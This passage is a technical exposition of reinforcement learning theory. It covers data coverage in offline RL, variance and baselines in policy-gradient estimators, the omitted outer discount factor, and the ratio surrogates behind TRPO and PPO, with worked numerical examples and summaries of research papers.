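Long tasks may also be hard because the data cover too few of the states that a good policy would visit. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) argues that uneven coverage becomes a larger problem over long horizons, since a new policy can drift away from the data long after it starts.

Poor coverage can also make bootstrapping errors multiply. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, describes a worst case in which the error grows from about √d at the last step to d^(H/2) at the first, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps. With four features and ten steps, the error grows from about 2 to about 1,000. As with the deadly triad, this growth depends on both poor coverage and bootstrapping.

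Missing data cannot explain the results on the combination lock, because the data in both studies covered every state and action. The results on the robot tasks are harder to interpret. Park and colleagues showed that standard methods improved with more data on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which they took as evidence that the scripts provided enough coverage, but versions with fewer objects also have far fewer arrangements to cover.

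Park and colleagues estimate that a billion transitions contain about 10 million basic actions, such as button presses. A 20-button puzzle has about a million on-off patterns, so the data contain about ten presses per pattern, yet SAC+BC scored only 16%. Missing patterns are unlikely to be the main problem, since n-step SAC+BC scored 71% on the same data. A 24-button puzzle has about 17 million patterns, so the data must leave many out. SHARSA still solved most of the test goals for that puzzle, but missing data could have contributed to the lower scores. The evidence that missing data hurt performance is strongest for the task with eight cubes, where every method almost always failed on two of the five goals.

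*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also found evidence for both explanations. Its method learns a model of the environment and trains on imagined sequences of steps. On the same recorded data of random actions by the HalfCheetah robot, the score rose from 24.4 with three-step sequences to 40.6 with 256-step sequences. The paper attributes most of the remaining failures to limited exploration in large mazes and to the difficulty of predicting physical contact over many steps.

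## Variance in the policy-gradient estimator and what baselines do to it

Most of the algorithms described so far learn values and derive their behaviour from them, whereas a policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. It treats the expected return J as a function of the policy's parameters θ, and moves θ along the gradient ∇J, the direction that raises J fastest. The learner cannot compute this gradient, so it follows an estimate from sampled behaviour. The estimate can be correct on average and still lead training to a poor policy.

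### Estimating the gradient without a model

Write τ for a trajectory (the states and actions of one episode), p(τ) for its probability under the current policy, and R(τ) for its return. The expected return is then the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all trajectories. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of lecture notes from Harvard, derives the estimator in three steps:

1. Only p(τ) depends on θ, so ∇J is the sum of R(τ)∇p(τ).
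2. By the chain rule, ∇p(τ) = p(τ)∇log p(τ). This turns the sum into an average, E[R(τ)∇log p(τ)], which the learner can estimate by running its policy.
3. The probability p(τ) is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ.

The result is

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a|s)]

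where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. The factor ∇log π(a|s), called the score, is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The learner can calculate it from its own policy, so it needs no model of the environment. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so their contribution to the gradient estimate averages to zero. Practical versions therefore multiply each score by only the return from that step onwards. This return contains no value estimates, so the method avoids the bootstrapping errors of TD learning but has the high variance of Monte Carlo returns.

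### Two actions with similar rewards

Suppose a one-step task has two actions, with rewards of 101 and 100. The policy has a single parameter, a logit θ, and chooses the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The expected return is 100 + p, so its gradient is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely. The table shows what the learner gets from one sample.

| Sampled reward | Score | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 100.5 |
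|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | −0.5 | −50 | 0.25 |

Without a baseline, the estimates average 0.25, but half of them have the wrong sign. Their standard deviation is 50.25, so the learner would need about 40,000 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. Almost all of this noise comes from the 100 points that both actions earn. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from the reward removes the noise completely.

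Subtracting a baseline does not change the average gradient estimate because the action probabilities sum to 1. In any state, the average of b(s)∇log π(a|s) is b(s) times the gradient of that sum, and the gradient is zero because the sum is constant. This holds for any b(s), however inaccurate, as long as it does not depend on the sampled action. If the learner instead subtracted each action's own reward, every estimate would be zero and the policy would never improve.

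Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the best constant baseline approaches the long-term average reward as the bias from discounting goes to zero. If the baseline can vary with the state, the variance is lowest at

b*(s) = E[‖g‖² Q(s, a)] / E[‖g‖²]

where g is the score. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, give this formula and show that any other baseline b adds E[‖g‖²](b − b*)² to the variance. (They also write the variance as the average of ‖g‖² times the variance of Q − b. That cannot hold in general, because it would mean that no baseline ever helps.)

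The usual baseline is the state value V(s), which is easier to estimate than b*, but the two can differ widely. If the policy in the example chooses the better action 90% of the time, V is 100.9 but b* is 100.1, because the rarer action has a larger score and so gets more weight in b*.

### Longer episodes

A baseline cannot remove noise that arises after the action. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with an even choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and each step has its own logit. The gradient for the first logit is 0.25 for any H. Even with the exact state value as the baseline, the estimate of this gradient varies with the H − 1 later random choices. Its standard deviation is √(H − 1)/4, which is about 2.5 for 100 steps and 7.9 for 1,000.

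The problem is worse if the episode is rewarded only when every choice is correct. The gradient then halves with each added step, and without a baseline, the standard deviation over H steps is about 2^(H/2) times the gradient. With 20 steps, it is about 1,000 times the gradient.

Jiang and colleagues describe a further problem in language-model agents that work over many turns. Some methods, including the group baselines common in language-model training, use one baseline for the whole episode. But an agent might have a 50% chance of success at the start and only 10% after a failed search. If V is close to b* in that state, a fixed baseline of 0.5 adds 16 times as much variance above the minimum as using no baseline (0.4² compared with 0.1²). Jiang and colleagues estimated state values in a search task by grouping states with identical observations, and found that the gap between those values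 and the fixed baseline could grow large as they allowed more turns.

### Bringing bootstrapping back

Bootstrapping can reduce the noise from later steps, as it does in TD learning. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, applied the idea behind TD(λ) to the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors from the action onwards:

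Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

With λ = 1, this is the Monte Carlo error, so V acts only as a baseline and adds no bias. With a lower λ, errors in V at later states can bias the gradient.

The bias can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose one action leads to state X, which then earns a reward of 1, and the other leads to state Y, which earns nothing. The learned value function wrongly assigns 0 to X and 0.5 to Y. Without discounting, the first action's true advantage is 1 higher than the second's, but GAE estimates this difference as 1.5λ − 0.5 on average. With λ = 0 the estimate is −0.5, so the policy moves towards Y however many samples the learner collects. The estimate has the correct sign when λ exceeds 1/3, and it is 0.925 at λ = 0.95.

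Schulman and colleagues considered bias more harmful than variance because more data cannot remove bias. Their experiments still favoured a small amount of bootstrapping. When they taught a simulated two-legged robot to run, they found that λ between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best and that λ = 0 caused too much bias. When the robot had to stand up instead, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave roughly the same results.

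The estimate also depends on the order of updates. If the learner fits its value function to the new data before calculating the advantages, it can overfit until every TD error is zero, which makes the estimated gradient zero too. Schulman and colleagues therefore calculated the advantages with the old value function.

### Equal variance, different outcomes

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether two baselines that give the same variance work equally well, as they would if only variance mattered. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so b* + ε and b* − ε always give the same variance.

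The experiment used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started from a policy that chose the best action only about 0.6% of the time. With a baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline b*, all 15 runs in the main comparison reached the best action. With a baseline 0.5 below b*, the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the one worth 0.7. Some runs with b* also settled on that action. With the state value as the baseline, every run reached the best action, though sometimes slowly.

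These runs used natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. With one logit per action, sampling action a changes its logit by

α(r − b)/π(a)

where α is the step size. If b is lower than every reward, r − b is always positive, so whichever action the learner samples becomes more likely. The learner then samples the alternatives less often and has fewer chances to discover that they are better. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, a disappointing action becomes less likely after the learner samples it, which keeps the alternatives in play.

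A task with two actions, worth 1 and 0, shows how this can happen with an unbiased estimator. Suppose the actions start equally likely, the baseline is −1 and α = 0.5. If the learner samples the worse action first, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. Further samples of the same action raise it to 84%, 91% and 94%. Multiplying the probabilities of this sequence gives a chance of about 24% that the learner never samples the better action.

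Yet the average update always favours the better action by 0.5. When the worse action has a probability of 94%, sampling it moves the logit 0.53 in the wrong direction, while sampling the better action would move it about 18 in the right direction. The average is correct only because of this rare, large update, which a learner misses if it never samples the better action.

Chung and colleagues ran this task 100 times with each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. They also proved that for these two actions, a baseline more than 1 below b* can leave the learner stuck on the worse action forever. A baseline equally far above b* cannot, though the proof does not guarantee that the policy will settle on the better action.

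With only two actions, b* is safe because both possible updates favour the better action, but this no longer holds with three. If the policy mostly chooses the action worth 0.7 and the other two are equally rare, b* is about 0.5, so sampling the 0.7 action makes it even more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 would have higher variance, but every update would favour the best action, and Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline leads to the best policy with probability 1. Choosing one requires rough estimates of what the best two actions are worth, which a learner usually lacks.

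The proofs of permanent failure apply to natural policy gradient. Ordinary policy gradient makes smaller updates as the policy becomes more certain, and Chung and colleagues proved that with two actions it eventually finds the better one whatever the baseline. But this can take a very long time, and some of their runs were still stuck when training ended.

Another experiment used a grid of four rooms, where the agent had to pass nearby goals worth 0.3 or 0.6 to reach one worth 1. With natural policy gradient, lower baselines reduced the policy's randomness sooner and generally lowered the return. With a baseline 1 below b*, the agent eventually could not reach any goal in time. Higher baselines did better but still fell short of the best policy. With ordinary policy gradient, the difference was small, and in one version the higher baseline gave the lower return. A higher baseline therefore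 encourages exploration but does not always improve the return.

### Why the state value works as a baseline

Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explained why using the state value as a baseline prevents natural policy gradient from settling permanently on a worse action, which can happen without a baseline. The baseline's effect on variance cannot be the reason, because the variance includes a term for each action that grows without limit as the action becomes rare, whether the term is (r(a) − V)²/π(a) with the baseline or r(a)²/π(a) without it.

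Whether the learner ever tries another action depends on how quickly the chance of trying one falls. If that chance is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the learner has a 1/2 chance of never trying one. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the learner is certain to try another action eventually. The dividing line between these cases is a chance that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

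Without a baseline, repeatedly sampling an action with a positive reward raises its logit by at least a fixed amount each time, so the probability of the alternatives falls exponentially. With the state value V as the baseline, the updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. If the policy almost always chooses an action worth 0.7, V is close to 0.7, so r − V is close to zero for that action. The probability of the alternatives then falls no faster than 1/t, and the learner keeps trying them. Once a better action has become likely enough to raise V above 0.7, each sample of the 0.7 action makes it less likely.

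Mei and colleagues proved that the policy then converges to the best one with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Convergence can be slow. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with an 88% chance of choosing an action worth 0.95, while the best was worth 0.97. It took about eight million updates to stop favoring the worse action. The proofs also assume that the learner knows the exact state value, and with noisy rewards they use a step size that depends on the true average rewards.

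### Better value estimates in plain policy gradient

In practice, a neural network has to learn the state value while the policy is changing. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) argues that the accuracy of this network explains much of PPO's advantage over plain policy gradient. PPO is the most widely used policy-gradient algorithm in the field, and its advantage is usually attributed to the limit it puts on how far the policy can move in each round of training.

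PPO also trains its value network much more than plain policy gradient does. In Wang and colleagues' settings, both algorithms collected 2,048 steps of experience per round. PPO went through them ten times in batches of 64, updating its policy and value networks 320 times each, while plain policy gradient updated each network once. Wang and colleagues kept plain policy gradient's single policy update and increased only the number of value updates.

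The comparison used five simulated robots, with five runs each. Plain policy gradient improved with more value updates, and its value error shrank towards zero. With 50 or more value updates per round, it roughly matched PPO on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah and outperformed it on Ant and Humanoid. The policy still received only one update per round, so extra policy training cannot explain the improvement.

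The value network affects the gradient in two ways, as a baseline and, when λ is below 1, as a source of bootstrapped estimates. Wang and colleagues also compared λ = 0.95 with λ = 1, where the value network serves only as a baseline. The table shows average returns after five million steps, or ten million for HalfCheetah.

| Algorithm | λ | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, 100 value updates | 0.95 | 2,602 | 3,458 | 4,929 |
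| Plain policy gradient, 100 value updates | 1 | 2,323 | 3,124 | 4,381 |
| PPO | 0.95 | 1,965 | 2,528 | 4,489 |
| PPO | 1 | 1,611 | 1,432 | 2,604 |

Removing bootstrapping reduced plain policy gradient's return by about 10% on each robot, while PPO's return fell by over 40% on Walker and HalfCheetah. A well-trained value network was therefore useful even when it served only as a baseline. But the table does not include plain policy gradient with few value updates, so it cannot show how much of the original improvement came from a better baseline and how much from less biased bootstrapping.

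The comparison with PPO is less conclusive. PPO's results on HalfCheetah varied widely between runs, and on every robot except Hopper, plain policy gradient used a learning rate more than twice PPO's. On Ant and Humanoid, PPO did much better when Wang and colleagues used larger batches and only two passes through the data. These changes reduced the updates to both networks from 320 to 8 per round, so more value training cannot explain the gain. Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's poor default results on these two robots to excessive policy updates. They limit their conclusions to continuous control, and they measured value errors and returns rather than how closely the estimated gradients matched the true ones.

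## The discount factor that many policy-gradient methods leave out

Baselines and better value estimates make a policy-gradient estimate less noisy, but many implementations also estimate something other than the gradient of their stated objective. When the objective is the discounted return from the start of an episode, the exact gradient contains the discount factor in two places:

∇J_γ = E[Σ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ)]

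The sum runs over the steps of the episode, starting at t = 0. The inner discount, in Q_γ, gives less weight to rewards that come long after the action. The outer discount, γᵗ, gives less weight to actions that come late in the episode. For example, a reward at step 150 has a weight of γ¹⁵⁰ in the objective. In the term for an action at step 100, Q_γ supplies a factor of γ⁵⁰ and the outer discount supplies γ¹⁰⁰.

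Most implementations keep the inner discount, which limits the noise from distant rewards, and drop the outer one, which would nearly stop the policy from learning from late steps. At γ = 0.99, the outer discount gives an action at step 500 a weight of 0.0066, and the second half of a 1,000-step episode only 0.7% of the total weight. Researchers usually judge a finished policy by its undiscounted return, in which late steps count as much as early ones.

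Thomas (2014) showed in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* that several popular algorithms did not estimate the discounted gradient, although they were claimed to. He argued that they were better suited to maximising the average reward per step, but left open whether the update without the outer discount was the gradient of some other objective.

### An update that is the gradient of no function

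Nota and Thomas proved that the update without the discount factor need not be the gradient of any function, by showing that it can fail the cross-derivative test, as TD(0) does. In the first state of their example, action 1 leads to the second state and action 2 ends the episode. In the second state, action 1 earns a reward of 1, action 2 earns nothing, and the episode ends either way.

Each state has its own logit, θ₁ or θ₂, which sets the probability of action 1 there, p₁ or p₂. The discounted return is γp₁p₂. With p′ = p(1 − p) for the rate at which a probability rises with its logit, the average updates are:

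| Update | Change to θ₁ | Change to θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| With the outer discount | γp₁′p₂ | γp₁p₂′ |
| Without it | γp₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |

In the second row, the change to θ₁ varies with θ₂ at the rate γp₁′p₂′, while the change to θ₂ varies with θ₁ at the rate p₁′p₂′. These rates differ for every γ below 1 and every setting of the logits. In their October 2026 revision of the paper, Nota and Thomas state the strong form of the result, that no function has this update as its gradient, even within a small region of parameter values.

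Failing the test does no harm in this example. For any γ above 0, both changes are positive, so the policy still learns to choose action 1 twice, which is optimal. TD(0) also converges under suitable conditions.

Nota and Thomas also found a general formula for the update. It is a weighted sum of the gradients of V_γ(s) over all states, where each state's weight is the probability of starting there plus 1 − γ times the expected number of later visits. The weights depend on the policy, because the policy affects which states the agent reaches, but the update treats them as fixed.

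### Exact updates towards the worst policy

A second example shows that leaving out this dependence can be disastrous. The agent makes two decisions, and the second also determines a large reward one step later:

| Reward | If the agent chooses action 1 | If the agent chooses action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | +1 | −1 |
| Second decision | −2 | +2 |
| One step after the second decision | +100 | −100 |

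The policy has a single parameter, so it chooses action 1 with the same probability p in every state. The discount factor is 0, which means that Q contains only the immediate reward. The first decision then contributes 2p(1 − p) to the average update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The outer discount would multiply the second contribution by zero. The result depends on which discounts the learner applies:

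| Discounts in the update | Average update |
|---|---|
| Both: gradient of the discounted return | 2p(1 − p) |
| Neither: gradient of the undiscounted return | 198p(1 − p) |
| Inner only | −2p(1 − p) |

The discounted return is 2p − 1 and the undiscounted return is 198p − 99, so both are highest when the agent always chooses action 1. With only the inner discount, each update lowers p, so the policy approaches always choosing action 2. The two returns approach −1 and −99, their lowest possible values. These updates are exact averages, so collecting more data would not help.

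The failure depends on the shared parameter. With a separate logit for each state, the agent would learn action 1 for the first decision and action 2 for the second. Its discounted return would be 1, the best possible. Its undiscounted return would be −97, but that loss would come from ignoring all future rewards, and restoring the outer discount would not fix it.

*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact updates without the outer discount reach the best discounted return if each state has its own policy parameters and episodes can start in any state. Neural networks do not meet the first condition, because they share weights across states. Nota and Thomas add that an agent must use the same policy in states it cannot tell apart.

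The failure in this example also depends on the extreme discount. For other values of γ, the average update is (200γ − 2)p(1 − p), which has the correct sign when γ exceeds 0.01. However, Nota and Thomas note that similar failures can occur in long tasks even when γ is 0.99 or higher. Such a failure occurs if 100 steps separate the two decisions and 500 steps separate the second decision from the large reward. At γ = 0.99, the average update is then about −0.69p(1 − p), although both returns still rise with p.

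When the conflict between states is less extreme, omitting the outer discount reduces the return much less at ordinary discount factors. In *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Pan, Ye and colleagues changed the first example so that the agent must choose action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, while its policy must be nearly the same in both. Without the outer discount, the policy earns a fraction 4γ/(1 + γ)² of the best possible return. This is 89% at γ = 0.5 and 99.997% at γ = 0.99, though Pan and colleagues call the result highly suboptimal.

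### Eight algorithms and their papers

Nota and Thomas also reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular code library, and the papers that introduced them. The algorithms included PPO, TRPO, A3C, SAC and TD3. None of the eight applied an explicit outer discount, and only one of the papers mentioned this.

The A3C and ACKTR papers wrongly presented an expression without the outer discount as the gradient of the expected discounted return. The SAC paper cited Thomas for the claim that such methods optimise average reward, but his result holds only under a condition that many tasks don't meet. Nota and Thomas considered statements in three other papers misleading.

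The proof does not apply directly to all eight algorithms. It assumes exact action values and fresh data from the current policy, whereas SAC and TD3 learn from stored data and ACKTR rescales its gradient. PPO and TRPO build a temporary objective from each batch of data. This objective has a gradient, but the objective changes with every batch, so its existence does not show what PPO optimises over a whole training run.

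### A biased estimate of the undiscounted gradient

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, gave the update a more favourable interpretation. He compared it with the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is usually closer to what researchers want. Let d(s) be the weight of each state in the general formula for the update. Nota showed that the undiscounted return J equals the sum of d(s)V_γ(s) over all states, for any γ. By the product rule, its gradient is

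∇J = Σ d(s)∇V_γ(s) + Σ V_γ(s)∇d(s)

The first sum is the update without the outer discount, and the second is its error. The policy affects d(s) only through later visits, each weighted by 1 − γ, so the error is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the example with the ±100 reward, the error is 200(1 − γ)p(1 − p). At γ = 0.99, the update is 196p(1 − p), close to the correct 198p(1 − p).

The constant can be large in long tasks. In the version with a 500-step delay, the correct undiscounted gradient is still 198p(1 − p), but the update has the wrong sign even at γ = 0.99.

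Nota also proved that gradually raising γ towards 1 during training can remove the bias. If 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast as the step size, and the step sizes meet the usual conditions, the undiscounted gradient converges to zero, as it would with ordinary gradient ascent. But practical algorithms usually keep γ fixed, and raising it brings back the noise that the inner discount was meant to reduce.

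### Why practice tolerates the mismatch

Restoring the outer discount can lower the discounted return, the measure it is supposed to improve. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) compared standard PPO with a version that restores the outer discount, using two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and six discount factors between 0.9 and 0.995. Standard PPO had the higher discounted return in 8 of the 12 combinations.

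Zhang and colleagues suspected that late steps help a network learn useful features even when those steps barely affect the objective. To test this, they built a third version with two policies that shared most of their network. The first policy controlled the robot and trained with the outer discount. The second trained with the remaining weight, 1 − γᵗ, so late steps influenced the robot mainly through the shared layers. This version beat the corrected PPO in all eight combinations where standard PPO had, and roughly matched standard PPO in five of them.

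The researchers then reversed the sign of every reward once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05, which happens about 300 steps into an episode at γ = 0.99. Standard PPO now did much worse than both other versions in 10 of the 12 combinations. As in Nota and Thomas's example, the late steps required different behaviour from the early ones, and the update gave them too much weight. Dropping the outer discount therefore helps when late steps resemble early ones and hurts when they conflict.

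The inner discount can help even when the goal is the undiscounted return. On six robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that PPO always worked best with an inner discount below 1. Lower variance explains part of this. But with γ = 1, when they averaged the value network's targets over extra sampled next states, which should have reduced the variance further, performance fell sharply on four of the six tasks. With γ = 0.99, the extra samples caused no such general decline. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the network generalises less well when it learns undiscounted values.

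The harm from dropping the outer discount also depends on the optimiser. Pan and colleagues trained a simple policy-gradient method on five simulated control tasks and found that dropping the discount clearly hurt performance on two of them, Inverted Pendulum and Reacher. On the other three, both versions stopped improving early, so the comparison provides little evidence. Smaller learning rates, adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and penalties for moving far from the current policy all reduced the harm. These measures limit the damage from individual updates, but they cannot correct an average update that points the wrong way. In the example with the ±100 reward, an adaptive optimiser would change how fast p falls, but p would still fall.

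Even when omitting the outer discount leaves the final policy unchanged, it can affect how quickly training reaches that policy. Wang and colleagues analyzed policies that have separate parameters for each state, in problems where each state has a single best action. They derived the long-run ratio of the shortfall in return without the outer discount to the shortfall with it. This ratio is the average, over states, of a state's share of the discounted visits divided by its share of all visits. Omitting the discount slows learning if it takes weight away from a state that already has little.

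Suppose a task has two states, and the first accounts for 10% of all visits but half of the discounted visits. Dropping the outer discount then multiplies the long-run shortfall by (0.5/0.1 + 0.5/0.9)/2, or about 2.8. If the second state instead has 10% of all visits but only 5% of the discounted ones, dropping the discount reduces the shortfall by 22%. In experiments with neural networks, Wang and colleagues also found that either version, with or without the outer discount, could learn faster, and that the two generally behaved more alike as γ approached 1.

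*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes estimating an average correction for each state instead of multiplying each sample by γᵗ. The average varies less than the individual factors, but estimating it requires training an additional network.

### When the omission changes nothing

In a one-step episode, t is always 0, so the outer discount is 1. When γ = 1, the outer discount is also 1 at every step, and the update is the exact gradient of the undiscounted return.

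The second case covers much of the recent work on language models. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, note that some of this work sets γ = 1, whereas most convergence proofs for policy gradients assume γ < 1. They extend the theory to tasks without discounting. *SeeUPO* (2026) analyses an estimator that subtracts the average return of a group of samples from each sample's return. It proves that the resulting gradient is unbiased at γ = 1, but the gradient becomes biased once the objective includes discounting.

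## Learning from samples drawn by an older or different policy

Even with the right discounting, a policy-gradient estimate is valid only for the policy that produced the samples, called the rollout policy. Each update changes the policy, so keeping the estimate valid would require collecting new data after every update. Most practical algorithms reuse each batch instead. PPO does this by optimising a ratio surrogate, which approximates the expected return only near the rollout policy.

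### The ratio surrogate

Suppose the rollout policy μ chose an action 20% of the time, and the new policy π would choose it 40% of the time. To get the right average for π, we weight each sample by the ratio ρ = π(a|s)/μ(a|s), so each sample of this action counts twice. This correction is exact in a one-step task. In a longer task, π would also reach different states, so an exact correction must also multiply by the ratios of all the earlier actions. That product can become extremely large or small.

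The ratio surrogate avoids the product. Its derivation has three steps:

1. On average, the advantage A^μ(s, a) equals the TD error under V^μ, and the TD errors of an undiscounted episode add up to the return minus the value of the starting state.
2. Averaging over episodes generated by π gives an exact identity, J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[Σ A^μ(s, a)], where J is the expected return.
3. The learner has only the states that μ visited, so it keeps those states and corrects only the choice of action in each one.

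The result is

L(π) = E_μ[Σ ρ A^μ(s, a)]

When π equals μ, every ratio is 1 and the average advantage is 0, so L and the true improvement are both 0. The gradient of ρ at that point is ∇log π, so the gradient of L equals the policy gradient. When π differs from μ, the two gradients generally differ, because L doesn't account for how changing the policy changes the states it visits.

One example is a task with two steps and two actions, where the learner earns 1 if its two choices differ. Its policy has one parameter and chooses action 1 with the same probability p in both steps. The expected return is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. If the rollout policy has p = 0.3, its return is 0.42, and working out the advantages gives L = 0.8(p − 0.3).

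| New p | Gain according to the surrogate | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | −0.42 |

The surrogate and the true gain match in both value and slope only at p = 0.3. Maximising the surrogate without any limit leads to p = 1, where the learner always repeats its first action and earns nothing.

### How TRPO and PPO limit the change

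In this example the surrogate overstates the gain by 2(p − 0.3)², so the error grows with the square of the change in policy. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, relies on a general bound of the same form. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, state it as

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2γξD²/(1 − γ)²

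Here ξ is the largest absolute advantage, and D is the most probability that the update moves from some actions to others in any one state (the maximum total variation distance). Apart from estimation error, repeatedly maximising the right-hand side can never make the policy worse.

Qi and colleagues also prove a version for undiscounted tasks with T steps and one final reward. The penalty becomes 2T(T − 1)ξD², where ξ is now the largest absolute reward. In the two-step example, the penalty is 4(p − 0.3)². The guaranteed gain is highest at p = 0.4, where it is 0.04 and the true gain is 0.06. If the learner then collects new data and repeats the calculation, p rises to 0.45, and each further round halves the remaining distance to the optimum at 0.5.

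The guarantee allows only tiny steps in long tasks. The surrogate cannot exceed 2ξD/(1 − γ), so the bound guarantees an improvement only if D is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 1% at γ = 0.99. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and limits the KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two policies. In practice it limits the average over the states it has seen rather than the maximum over all states. The bound motivates the algorithm but no longer guarantees that each step improves the policy.

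PPO, from 2017, replaces TRPO's expensive constrained optimisation with a simpler rule. For each sample it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the objective for an action with an advantage of +1 and for one with an advantage of −1.

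| Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 (no gradient) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 (no gradient) | −1.5 |

Once a good action has become more than 20% more likely, or a bad action more than 20% less likely, further change in the same direction does not raise the objective. But if a good action has become less likely, or a bad one more likely, the gradient remains and pushes the action's probability back towards its value under the old policy.

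The ratio can move past its limit despite clipping. Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping has no effect on that update, however large it is. After a sample's ratio reaches the limit, updates from other samples can still push it further, because they change the same network.

### What Ilyas and colleagues measured

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018, revised 2020), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested how closely PPO and TRPO followed this theory in practice. They trained small networks to control three simulated robots (Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper), collecting about 2,000 steps of experience per round, the usual amount at the time. They examined the gradient, the value network and the surrogate at several points in training.

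Ilyas and colleagues approximated the true gradient using ten million state-action pairs from a single policy, then compared its direction with estimates from smaller samples. Estimates from 2,000 pairs matched it poorly, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. Estimates got worse as training went on and were worst on Humanoid, the hardest task. The actual parameter steps, which the algorithms compute indirectly from these gradients, were no better.

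Two thousand steps also contain few independent samples. Once a robot can stay upright for 1,000 steps, 2,000 steps cover only about two episodes, which may explain part of the decline during training.

The value network matched its bootstrapped training targets well, even on states outside its training data. But its estimates on those states were off by about 50% from the returns the policy actually earned. As with the Bellman error, a close match to the targets did not mean the values were accurate.

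Using the value network as a baseline reduced the variance of the gradient a little. A much more accurate baseline, fitted to five million pairs from the current policy, reduced it far more. Yet agents trained with the ordinary value network received almost ten times as much reward as agents trained with no baseline. This large difference in reward, despite the small reduction in variance, fits the later finding by Chung and colleagues that baselines do more than reduce variance.

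Ilyas and colleagues also moved the policy in the direction of an update and measured both the surrogate objective and the true reward, using a million state-action pairs for each measurement of the reward. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, a step often raised the surrogate but lowered the true reward.

Ilyas and colleagues then recomputed the updates with several orders of magnitude more data. TRPO's steps now matched the true reward much more closely, so noise had probably caused most of its errors. PPO's steps still lowered the true reward, which more data should have prevented if noise were the only cause. They concluded that the surrogate itself might be a poor proxy. The size of PPO's steps may also have contributed, since they found that better gradient estimates can require a lower learning rate.

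The agents nevertheless kept improving throughout training. A noisy gradient can be useful if its errors point in different directions each time. Suppose that each step has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with a true gradient whose direction stays fixed. After 1,000 steps of length 1, the components along the true gradient add up to 100, while the random components largely cancel, leaving about 31. This could explain improvement despite noise, but not despite a systematic error in the surrogate, and Ilyas and colleagues left open why the algorithms worked as well as they did.

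### A convergence proof for PPO

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats PPO as ordinary policy gradient with extra steps. On each batch, the first step follows an estimate of the true gradient. Later steps reuse the data and are biased because they leave out the probability ratios of earlier actions, use the old policy's advantages, and clip the current action's ratio.

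Döring and colleagues proved that this bias is at most a constant R times the distance between the current parameters and those that generated the data. If the learner could compute every average exactly and kept its step size small enough, the smallest squared gradient reached during training would be at most

2Δ/(ηCK) + η²K²R²G²/3

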